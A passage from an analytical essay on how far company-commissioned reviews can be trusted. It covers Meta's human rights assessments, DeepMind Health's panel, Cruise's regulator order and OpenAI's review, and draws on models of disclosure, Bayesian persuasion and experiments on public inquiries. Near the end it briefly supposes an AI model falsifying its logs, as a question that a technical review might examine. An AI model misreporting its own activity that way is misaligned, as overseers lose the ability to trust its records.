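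The audit led to 117 recommendations and actions. In its human rights report for 2020 and 2021, Meta wrote that by November 2021 it had implemented 65, was still working on 42 and was considering whether eight were feasible. The passage doesn't account for the other two. Meta did the counting itself. Outsiders could confirm that it had set up a civil rights team in November 2020, but they can't see the training and internal decisions that many recommendations concern. "Implemented" may also mean only that a new policy exists.

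In 2018 Facebook also published an assessment of its role in Myanmar, where people had used the platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, before and during the army's massacres. The reviewers came from BSR, a nonprofit consultancy that companies pay for advice. Facebook agreed with them that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. By then it had hired about a hundred Burmese-speaking moderators. Outsiders could count the moderators, but the number showed only that Facebook had spent money on moderation, not whether it worked. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested the moderation by submitting eight advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya. The sample was small, but Facebook approved all eight. Global Witness withdrew them before they could run.

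BSR also assessed how Meta had handled posts about the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Its report, which Meta published in September 2022, found that the company had removed too much Arabic content and left up too much harmful Hebrew content. BSR considered the bias unintentional but concluded that it had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression. Meta responded to each of the 21 recommendations. It committed fully to ten and partly to four, said it would study six, and rejected one. A year later it published an update on its progress. Because the commitments were public and specific, critics could cite them when researchers found that Meta had again removed many peaceful pro-Palestinian posts in late 2023.

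Two months before publishing the Israel and Palestine report, Meta had released only its own four-page account of its India assessment. The company had hired the law firm Foley Hoag to examine its role in spreading hate speech in the country, Facebook's largest market by number of users. The firm interviewed more than 40 activists, journalists and other members of civil society.

*TIME* reported that Meta's summary of Foley Hoag's review mentioned recommendations on topics such as content moderation and oversight but did not disclose any of them. The summary's next seven paragraphs described what Meta was already doing. The most serious allegation was that Facebook had been lenient toward hate speech by supporters of India's ruling party to protect its business there. Facebook's top executive in India had resigned in October 2020 after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that she had intervened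 to keep some of these supporters' accounts online. According to the summary, Foley Hoag had heard allegations of bias but "did not assess or reach conclusions" about them.

In APC's *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022), a January letter to Meta, civil society groups had already complained about the long delay and cited a news report that the company's human rights team seemed to be narrowing the scope. The missing conclusion on bias is consistent with that report but doesn't prove it, since Foley Hoag may have thought it lacked the data to decide.

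### Why Meta withheld the India assessment

Meta (2022) told its critics that its reason was safety, citing a United Nations principle that disclosures should not endanger staff or the people affected. It said it had consulted human rights and legal experts, and that no other technology company had published anything from this kind of country review.

Publishing the full report could have endangered some of the people Foley Hoag interviewed, because they had criticised powerful politicians and violent groups, and even an anonymous quotation can identify its source. That is a good reason to remove names and identifying details, but a much weaker reason to withhold a recommendation such as hiring more moderators. *Meta*, a statement by the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19, proposed publishing the report with the dangerous parts redacted and writing future assessments so that they could be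 published in full. Cruise had heavily redacted its engineers' report, and readers could still follow the main findings.

Some of the people Meta said it was protecting wanted more disclosure. Ritumbra Manuvie, a legal scholar whom Foley Hoag had interviewed, called the summary a "cover up". Access Now's *Meta Human Rights* objected that secrecy showed contempt for participants. Human Rights Watch (2022) asked about the rest of the assessment, and Meta replied that it had no plans to publish more.

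Meta's own use of the assessment also weakens its case. In its reply, the company reported Foley Hoag's findings that its platforms gave civil society room to organise and gave voters useful information, but it kept the firm's recommendations to itself. The summary it had already published included a disclaimer that Meta did not necessarily accept any of the firm's findings or methods.

Meta may have had a commercial motive for withholding the full India report, because a finding of bias towards the ruling party could have harmed it with both its critics and the Indian government. India was also a much larger market than Myanmar. However, Meta did publish BSR's findings on Israel and Palestine, which was also a politically sensitive subject. Without the full India report, outsiders cannot tell whether its contents posed a greater danger to the interviewees or to the company.

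Secrecy also makes it nearly impossible to check whether a company followed a review's recommendations. Meta said that it had increased its moderation staff for India, covered 20 Indian languages besides English and changed two content policies. It may have made these changes because Foley Hoag recommended them, or it may have ignored the firm's main advice and listed other work. Using a cruder measure, Manuvie's foundation said Facebook had removed 16 of the more than 600 hateful India-based pages the foundation had reported.

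### DeepMind Health's standing reviewers

DeepMind, a British AI company that Google had bought in 2014, tried a more permanent form of independent review. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, began giving DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was testing Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient may have acute kidney injury. Most of the patients did not have that condition, and nobody had properly told them that a Google company would get their records. *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the data sharing in April 2016.

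That July, DeepMind set up a panel of unpaid outsiders to examine its health work and publish a report every year. The company chose the members, who included Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair and Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. Unlike Quinn Emanuel, the panel could begin work without a scandal and was not limited to a single question. It could also check the following year whether the company had taken its advice.

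In its first report, in 2017, the panel criticised DeepMind's original agreement with the Royal Free and its failure to involve patients and the public early enough. In the second, in June 2018, the reviewers wanted DeepMind to explain how it would make money from health care and how independent it was of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They thought people would worry about these questions however well DeepMind behaved.

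Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google and that it would dissolve the review panel, which had asked what would protect the health work from Alphabet's control. The company said it had designed the panel for a British business and that the panel was unlikely to suit a global one. Even if that is true, a global business could have had a larger panel.

There is no sign that DeepMind made the move to silence the reviewers. The panel could publish unwelcome findings, which many reviewers cannot do, but its design was weak because it had no power over the company's decisions and the company that had created it could close it.

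### What the data regulator changed

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had been investigating the same arrangement. In July 2017 it ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, mainly because patients would not have expected the hospitals to use their records in this way. The ICO did not fine the trust, but required it to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effects on privacy and commission an outside audit. The trust had to share the audit results with the ICO, which reserved the right to publish them.

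The Royal Free hired the law firm Linklaters, whose audit appeared in June 2018. The lawyers concluded that the hospitals were using Streams lawfully. They examined how the app was operating by then and did not reconsider whether the original tests had been lawful, which the ICO had already ruled on. That division was sensible, but a newspaper reader who saw that lawyers had found Streams lawful could easily have thought they had cleared the original project too.

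The audit was compulsory, but the Royal Free still chose and paid the auditors. It could not keep the result secret, because the ICO would receive it and had the power to publish it. The audit also followed an outside ruling against the trust's past conduct, so the trust could not use a favourable finding about its current practice to replace that ruling. In 2019 the ICO said the trust had completed the required steps.

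The ICO ruled against the hospitals, which were legally responsible for the patients' records, and not against DeepMind. The voluntary panel therefore remained the only outside body regularly examining DeepMind's health work, and the company was free to close it, which it later did.

### From finding to consequence

Companies usually accept recommendations, because accepting them is easy. Cruise accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations on the day it published them. Whether companies then act on them depends on who has to respond, by when, and who checks.

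| Review | What the public could read | Who could insist on action | Later check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinn Emanuel on Cruise | Full report, with a redacted technical appendix | NHTSA and prosecutors, through their own settlements | Regular reports to both |
| Meta's civil rights audit | All three reports | Only Meta | Meta's own progress report |
| Foley Hoag on Meta in India | Four-page summary by Meta | Only Meta | None that outsiders could match to the recommendations |
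| DeepMind Health's panel | Annual reports | Only DeepMind | The panel's next report, until DeepMind closed it |
| Linklaters on the Royal Free | The audit | The ICO | The ICO's review of the undertaking |

A recommendation addressed to "the company" is easy to neglect because each manager can assume it is someone else's job. Quinn Emanuel found this problem at Cruise after the accident, when several senior people shared responsibility for the briefings and none took charge. Among other remedies, it recommended that every accident report be approved by both a regulatory lawyer and either a chief safety officer or a senior engineer. The board would then know whom to ask if a later report left something out.

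Quinn Emanuel attached few dates to its advice, but NHTSA set deadlines in its order to Cruise. The company had 60 days to submit a plan for improving its accident reports, and 30 more to revise the plan after receiving comments. Every 90 days, it then had to report on its operations, software changes, traffic violations and safety measures, and meet with NHTSA with GM's representatives present. The order was to last two years, with a possible third, and NHTSA could enforce it in court.

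OpenAI announced its March 2024 governance changes without giving a timetable or promising an outside check. Some consequences are immediate and need no timetable, as when Microsoft switched off services to an Israeli military unit.

Deadlines and checks that count completed recommendations also give companies a reason to finish the easy ones first and to describe them generously, as Power's argument about auditing would predict. Meta could report progress on most of its civil rights recommendations without showing that users faced less discrimination. A better check measures the harm itself, as Global Witness did with its advertisements and NHTSA could do with its reports on traffic violations.

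NHTSA had little time to find out whether its order worked, because GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The order also applied to Cruise's successors, but there would soon be few driverless trips to report.

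## How much a favourable finding should persuade, and how much it does

When a company publishes only a short summary of a review, readers learn that the reviewers cleared a leader or a decision, but have to work out how far this should change their minds. They can do this fairly exactly with probability theory if they can estimate how often the same review would have cleared a bad decision.

### What a clearance is worth

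Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. In a hypothetical group of 200 boards that each kept a chief executive after a scandal, half decided well and half decided badly. Every board then hires reviewers. Before seeing any review, a reader who knows nothing else about a particular board should put the chance that its decision was sound at 50%.

Suppose reviewers examine 200 decisions, half of them sound, and clear 90% of the sound ones and 70% of the unsound ones. Of the 160 decisions they clear, 90 are sound, so a favourable finding raises the chance that a decision was sound from 50% to about 56%. If the reviewers instead clear only 20% of the unsound decisions, 90 of the 110 they clear are sound, and the chance rises to about 82%.

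Readers who don't start at 50% can multiply their initial odds that the decision was sound by the rate at which the review clears sound decisions divided by the rate at which it clears unsound ones. This ratio is about 1.3 for the lenient review and 4.5 for the strict one.

| Belief before the review | After a lenient clearance | After a strict clearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 24% | 53% |
| 50% | 56% | 82% |
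| 80% | 84% | 95% |

Both reviews clear sound decisions equally often and differ only in how often they clear unsound ones, which outsiders can almost never observe. The table also shows that two reasonable people can trust the same strict review and still disagree afterwards, because they began with different views of how likely the decision was to be sound.

A lenient review is much more informative when it goes against the sponsor. The lenient reviewers in the example criticise 10 sound decisions and 30 unsound ones, so their criticism lowers a reader's belief that a decision was sound from 50% to 25%, while their approval raises it only to 56%. The changes have to be uneven because a reader who understands the review can't expect the result to make her more confident on average. Approval has an 80% chance and criticism a 20% chance, so her average belief after the review is still 50%.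 If everyone knows that a review is bound to clear the chief executive, the clearance gives them no reason to change their minds.

Favourable findings from lenient reviews can add up, but slowly. It would take six to equal one from a strict review, and only if the six reviews were independent of each other. Reviews that address the same narrow question using the same documents tend to contain the same mistakes, so a second adds little to the first.

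Nobody publishes how often law firms clear bad decisions, but readers can make a rough estimate by imagining that the accusation is true and asking what the reviewers would then have reported. Microsoft's first finding about harm in Gaza would probably have been "no evidence" whether or not the accusation was true, so it should have changed readers' views very little.

The clearance also has to address the reader's question. WilmerHale found that Sam Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal. Suppose, as a guess, that strict lawyers would say the same of 99% of candid executives and 80% of evasive ones. A reader who had thought it 50% likely that Altman was candid should then raise that to about 55%.

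Inquiry reports draw authority from stating who commissioned them, how well qualified the panel was and how much evidence it read, according to research by Brown discussed in *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's count of 30,000 documents is an example, but it is little help in judging how often the reviewers would have cleared an unsound decision.

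### How to read silence

When a company publishes only a summary of a review, its choice to withhold the rest is also evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an analysis of what a sceptical buyer should infer when a seller withholds information about a product.

Their argument applies equally well to reports. Suppose every company has a review graded from A (five points) to E (one point), with each grade equally common. A company can publish its grade or stay silent, but it can't lie. If every company stayed silent, the public would assume the average grade, three points. Companies with an A or a B would do better than that by publishing, so they publish. The remaining companies have a C, D or E, which averages two points, so those with a C publish as well. The average for D and E is one and a half, so companies with a D publish too. Only companies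 with an E stay silent, and the public therefore assumes that any silent company has an E.

The models also allow a company to be vague by naming a range that includes the truth. A sceptical audience should then assume the worst that fits the statement. On this reading, "did not mandate removal" means the conduct only just fell short of requiring removal, since a company with a better finding would have published it. That seems too harsh on Altman, for the same reasons economists have given for the argument's failure.

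Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that silence is less damning when publishing is costly. Suppose reviews score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and publishing costs a company the equivalent of 25 points. If every company scoring below 50 stays silent, the public's best estimate of a silent company's score is 25. A company scoring exactly 50 also nets 25 points by publishing, so it gains nothing either way. Companies above 50 publish and those below don't, so half of all reviews stay hidden, including many that are mediocre but not scandalous. If publishing cost only 10 points, only the worst fifth would stay hidden.

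OpenAI had a cost of this sort, since a detailed report could have helped Musk or the SEC in a legal case. But Verrecchia's cost is the same for every report, while legal risk depends on the findings. A report that a chief executive told the truth gives an opponent much less to use than one that lists his evasions. If favourable reports carry much less legal risk than unfavourable ones, then "our lawyers advised against it" is mildly bad news. It is only mild because even a favourable report can contain privileged interviews or an awkward sentence that an opponent would quote.

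Ronald Dye's 1985 explanation is that the silent party may have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the companies have no review, and outsiders can't tell which. A company with a poor score can then stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. On the same 0 to 100 scale, companies that score below about 41 stay silent, and the public rates any silent company at about 41, not far below the average of 50. If only a fifth of companies have no review, both the cutoff and the rating fall to about 31.

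When reviewers report orally, the sponsor can truthfully say that there is no report to publish. This resembles Dye's innocent case, except that the sponsor may have chosen not to have a written report. If a board chose oral briefings before the lawyers started, it can't have been reacting to what they found, so readers can infer little about the findings from that choice. The choice deserves more suspicion if the board had already heard some of the evidence when it asked the lawyers to write nothing down. A dated engagement letter would usually show when the board decided, and the company could publish the relevant page without revealing what any witness said.

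All this assumes that the audience thinks carefully about what silence implies, which people in a laboratory don't do very well. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants decided whether to disclose private information to others, who then acted on what they saw or didn't see. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld. The senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and those who expected less scepticism withheld more.

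The receivers trusted too much when they didn't get repeated feedback. Readers of a summary are usually in the same position after a corporate crisis, because they rarely see the withheld report and so rarely learn how wrong they were. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, suggests that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A journalist covering a commissioned review could do this by saying that the company has the report and won't release it. News stories often fail to distinguish a withheld report from one that doesn't exist.

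### A sponsor that designs the investigation

So far we have assumed that the sponsor chooses only what to say about the review. In practice the sponsor also chooses the question, the period covered and the access reviewers get. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that somebody can gain a lot by designing an investigation, even if the audience is fully rational, knows the design and sees the true result.

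"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. Suppose a board commissioning a review similarly wants employees and investors to support the chief executive. Everyone, including the board, thinks there is a 30% chance that he is fit for the job. Employees and investors will support him if they think the chance is at least 50%.

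The audience doesn't support the leader without a review. If the board orders a perfectly accurate one, the audience supports him only when he is fit, which is 30% of the time. The board can win support more often by ordering a review that always clears a fit leader and sometimes clears an unfit one.

Let *x* be the share of unfit leaders that the review clears. The audience's belief after a clearance is then

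0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The board wants *x*, the share of unfit leaders the review clears, to be as high as possible, since each extra clearance wins support. But if fewer than half of the cleared leaders are fit, a clearance no longer wins support. At exactly half, 0.7*x* = 0.3, so *x* is 3/7, or about 43%. The review then clears all of the fit leaders, who are 30% of the total, and three in seven of the unfit ones, which adds another 30%. It therefore clears 60% of leaders, although everybody knows that only 30% are fit.

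No other design does better. The audience's beliefs after the review have to average 30%, as in the earlier example. If it must reach at least 50% to give its support, it can do so at most 60% of the time, because 60% of 50% already uses up the whole 30%. To reach that limit, the board must make every failed review completely convincing, so that the audience's belief drops to zero. This is why the best design never fails a fit leader. (The model assumes that an audience at exactly 50% gives the sponsor the benefit of the doubt. If it didn't, the board would clear very slightly fewer.)

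The board's review does not make a rational audience right more often, even though the investigation is real and honestly reported. Of 100 leaders, 30 are fit, so without the review the audience would be right about 70 by rejecting them all. With the review, the audience correctly rejects the 40 unfit leaders it exposes and supports the other 60. Only 30 of those are fit, so the audience is again right about 70.

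Reviews are better when their audience is harder to persuade. If employees and investors insisted on 75% confidence that a leader was fit, the board could clear only one unfit leader in seven, and the overall clearance rate would fall to 40%. Investors with no say in a review's terms can therefore still improve it by stating in advance what would satisfy them, if the board believes them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sponsor has no use for an investigation when the audience already supports the leader, because a review can only reduce that support. This fits the fact that companies seldom order a review of a chief executive whom everyone trusts. It also suggests that a board should be least keen on a review just after it has persuaded its audience. OpenAI's new directors nevertheless went ahead with theirs after most of the staff had demanded Altman's return, perhaps because the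 departing directors had insisted on it, or because investors and regulators were still unsure.

### Assumptions that may fail

Real boards don't calculate that a review should clear three in seven unfit leaders, but they can get a roughly similar effect by giving the review a narrow scope or a short deadline. The model's other assumptions deserve more attention, because the results can change a lot if those assumptions are wrong.

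The most important condition is that the audience knows the review's design. Suppose the audience believes that the review clears 43% of unfit leaders when it really clears all of them. The audience will then support every leader, although only 30% are fit. That is 40 percentage points more support than the board could achieve if the audience knew the design. Secrecy can hurt an honest sponsor just as badly. If the audience suspects that the review would clear anybody, a fit leader cleared by a strict review will gain no support. A sponsor with a strict review should therefore want to publish its instructions, so an audience should wonder about a sponsor that doesn't.

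Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, analyses a sender who investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport what she finds. The audience is as sceptical as possible, and so learns everything she discovered. This is encouraging, but her findings are limited by what she looked for. The result also depends on an audience much more suspicious than the people in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Little (2023), in an overview of formal models of persuasion, considers only audiences that understand the speaker's strategy and update by Bayes' rule. That is a reasonable way to find out what is possible, but few people reading a press release meet those conditions.

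The prosecutor must also report the result, whatever it is, while a company can often withhold one. A board might order a second review if the first goes badly, and publish only a favourable one. An unfit leader's chance of being cleared would then rise from 43% to 67%, because he gets two attempts. Someone who knew about this practice should put the probability that a cleared leader is fit at only 39%, too low for him to keep his support. An audience that hadn't heard about the first review would still put it at 50%. Announcing a review at the start, as OpenAI did, makes it harder to hide a bad result.

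Boards may also know more about the chief executive than everyone else does, although in the example they are equally uncertain. Directors who have worked with him for years probably have a fair idea, and those who expect bad news have more reason to want a narrow question. The choice of question is therefore a clue to what they know, but a weak one, because a narrow question can also be quicker and fairer.

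Finally, people start with different beliefs. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuasion when the sender and the audience disagree from the outset. A company must also persuade several audiences. If employees give the chief executive a 40% chance of being fit and outside critics give him 10%, the review that clears three in seven unfit leaders raises the employees' estimate to 61% and the critics' to only 21%. The employees stay and the critics keep calling the review a whitewash, and both groups have reasoned correctly.

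The sponsor may not know the audience's starting beliefs. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how often defendants are guilty, facing an experienced judge who does. A board in the prosecutor's position would be unwise to design its review for an audience that starts at exactly 30%. If the audience starts at 25%, a clearance raises its belief to only 44%, and the board has paid for a review that persuades nobody. The board therefore has a selfish reason to make the review stricter than would be optimal in the simple model.

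### What British readers thought of an inquiry

Experiments on government inquiries give some idea of how real audiences react. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, tested the common beliefs that appointing an inquiry takes blame off the minister and that people trust a judge's report more than a politician's speech.

In July 2004, 474 UK citizens from an online survey company's panel took part in the study. They read a short newspaper-style story in which the Department of Health had approved a dangerous drug called Nerpo and been slow to withdraw it. The drug was fictional, but the story drew on a real scandal over the arthritis drug Opren in the 1980s. Respondents then answered simple questions about the facts, and the analysis covered only the 399 who got them all right.

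In the first experiment, half the respondents also read that the minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate "all aspects of the affair". They blamed the minister just as much as the other half did. So appointing an inquiry didn't protect him, at least in the minutes after people read about it.

The second experiment had four groups. Each read either a favourable or a critical assessment of the department, which came from either the judge's inquiry or a politician. The politician was the minister if the assessment was favourable and the leader of the opposition if it was critical. The wording was otherwise the same. Respondents rated how biased the assessment was, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan turned their answers into a credibility score out of ten.

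| Source | Credibility when it cleared the department | Credibility when it criticised the department |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |

Respondents found the judge more credible than a politician only when the report was critical. A judge who cleared the department was hardly more credible than the minister defending himself. Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this conditional credibility, meaning that people judge the inquiry by its conclusion. The effect didn't extend to judges in general, whom respondents trusted about as much after reading the favourable report as after reading the critical one.

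People who read a favourable assessment blamed the government less than those who read a critical one, rating its responsibility at 6.97 rather than 7.69 on a ten-point scale. The gap was about the same whether a judge or a politician gave the assessment, so the judge's authority had no measurable benefit for the government. The comparison can't show whether the favourable text reduced blame or the critical text increased it, because no group in this experiment read the story without an assessment.

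The respondents may have been reasoning quite well, rather than being closed-minded, when they rated the critical text as more accurate, because the story had made the department look bad. Suppose a reader gives the department a 20% chance of having acted properly, and thinks an inquiry is equally likely to be honest and always right, or captured by the government and always favourable. In 100 such cases, the honest inquiries would clear 10 departments and criticise 40, while the captured ones would clear all 50. A favourable finding would therefore lower the chance that the inquiry was honest from 50% to 17%, and a critical finding would raise it to 100%.

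The same reader should still become somewhat less critical of the department, since the chance that it behaved properly rises from 20% to 33%. A clearance can therefore help the accused a little while badly damaging the reviewers' reputation. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the favourable text in the experiment did lower blame a little.

The results come from one story in one country, and the sample wasn't representative of the British public. Almost two-thirds of respondents were women, for example. Sulitzeanu-Kenan found the same significant effects with and without adjusting the groups for sex and voting intention. A bigger concern is that respondents barely noticed the difference in tone between the two assessments, rating them less than one point apart on a ten-point scale of favourability. A blunter text might have had larger effects. People also already leaned towards blame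 in this story, so the result may not hold where they lean the other way.

### The Hutton Inquiry

A real case from a few months earlier was much the same. In July 2003 the British government appointed Lord Hutton, a senior judge, to investigate the death of David Kelly, a government weapons scientist. During the inquiry, lawyers and politicians praised Hutton's independence, and newspapers expected a damaging report. He refused to show ministers drafts of the report, which was published in January 2004 and was broadly favourable to the government.

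Public opinion of the Hutton inquiry fell sharply. In a YouGov poll at the end of that month, 55% called the report a whitewash and 26% found it judicious and balanced. Prime Minister Tony Blair gained little, since his rating on whether he had lied improved by only three points and stayed heavily negative. The chairman of a parliamentary committee later suggested to Hutton that he had been seen as a saint during the inquiry and an "establishment lackey" as soon as he reported, and Hutton agreed.

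Hutton's procedure had not changed between the praise and the mockery, but the critics had learned his conclusion. Those who were sure that the government had behaved badly could reasonably count that conclusion against him. They might also have had specific objections to how he read his terms of reference, and such objections were a large part of the argument after publication.

In the same poll, 54% wanted a judge to investigate the Iraq war and 32% didn't, which seems odd when people had just dismissed one inquiry. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's explanation is that people make up their minds early, from the news, and want an inquiry to confirm their view with authority. Another possibility is that they cared about the war, whereas Hutton had investigated Kelly's death. The Institute for Government blames repeated demands for inquiries partly on a wider failure to hold officials to account. Demand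 has grown. Goodwin and colleagues report that Britain averaged about four inquiries a decade from 1900 until the 1980s, and had 24 under way or announced in September 2025.

### When governments appoint inquiries

Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, found that newspaper coverage of British scandals, disasters and policy failures declined no faster after the government appointed a public inquiry, though politicians also have a reputation for using inquiries to make scandals go away. The study covered 40 cases between 1984 and 2003, 18 with an inquiry and 22 without, and coverage declined over time in both groups.

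This is evidence against the idea that an inquiry buries a story, but it isn't decisive, because governments don't order inquiries at random. If they choose the stories that would otherwise have lasted longest, the two groups could look alike even if inquiries shorten coverage. Newspaper coverage is also an imperfect measure of what the public cares about, though pollsters seldom ask about one affair often enough to provide a better one. Goodwin and colleagues cite a simpler objection from Stutz, who points out that hearings that lead the news are a poor way to bury an issue.

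A later study, Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), examined how governments decide whether to appoint an inquiry. It covered British crises from the same two decades, under the Thatcher, Major and Blair governments, and compared those that led to an inquiry with a random selection from 620 that didn't. Only about 6.6% of such issues led to an inquiry. Short-term blame avoidance, the amount of media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision. A later chapter, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, also reports that patterns of blame help predict whether a government appoints an inquiry.

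If appointing an inquiry doesn't reduce blame, as the 2006 experiment found, it isn't obvious why worry about blame should influence whether ministers appoint one. They may be mistaken about what an inquiry does for them. Sulitzeanu-Kenan also suggests a kind of bargain, in which critics agree to wait because the inquiry might prove them right, and the minister accepts that risk to gain time. The experiment couldn't detect this benefit because it measured opinions immediately. The bargain would also explain why a promise to investigate can calm people even if they would reject a favourable report, provided they think an unfavourable one is possible.

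The study matters to readers of reviews because crises that get an inquiry differ from those that don't, so comparing what happened afterwards cannot by itself show what inquiries achieve. The decision to hold an inquiry can also be informative. A minister who knows the facts are bad and is free to refuse an inquiry has good reason to do so, so a voluntary inquiry is slight evidence in the minister's favour. An inquiry that public pressure made impossible to refuse provides no such evidence. The Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system* describes a 2026 report which found that governments often act only when it becomes "politically dangerous not to order an inquiry".

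### From ministers to companies

Like ministers, boards decide whether anyone will investigate and on what terms, often while they are partly responsible for what went wrong. Media attention and fear of blame probably influence boards too. But the research on governments may not apply to companies. Goodwin and colleagues, who reviewed 57 works on public inquiries, deliberately excluded inquiries by private bodies.

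Conditional credibility is the result most likely to carry over, because its reasoning doesn't depend on politics. Anyone who strongly believes an accusation should lose some trust in a reviewer who rejects it. If anything, the effect should be stronger for companies. The inquiry in the experiment had a senior judge and the widest possible terms of reference, yet its favourable report did barely better than a minister's speech. A law firm hired by the accused company to answer a narrower question has less credibility to begin with.

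However, a company's most important audience may be on its side. The British respondents read a story that made them suspicious of the government, whereas most of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter demanding Altman's return before anyone investigated him. If people judge a review by whether its conclusion matches their own, those employees would have found a clearance credible, and the former directors' supporters would not. OpenAI could then have kept its staff's confidence even if the review persuaded none of its critics.

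Another difference is that investors should be harder to fool than voters. A voter loses almost nothing by being wrong about a minister, while a large investor who trusts the wrong chief executive can lose a great deal of money, and can often question the company in private. Even so, a rising share price or a successful funding round after a review is poor evidence that the review convinced people about the facts. An investor who doubts a leader's honesty may stay because she expects employees and other investors to stay, and a public clearance can help them all to expect this of each other.

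Most readers of a technical review of an AI system have no prior opinion on questions such as whether a model falsified its logs, so they might rely more on who did the work. They might also trust a report more if it contains some criticism, as METR and Redwood's did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's texts can't show how people react to such a mixture, because each was either favourable or critical.

The 2006 experiment would be easy to adapt. Respondents could read about an invented AI company whose chief executive is accused of misleading the board. Some would read a verdict from the company itself, and others would read the same words attributed to a law firm it had hired or to a regulator. The verdict could be favourable, critical or mixed. It would also be useful to show some respondents the reviewers' instructions, to test whether people trust a clearance less when they can see that the question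 was narrow. One group should get no verdict, to test whether a clearance lowers blame.
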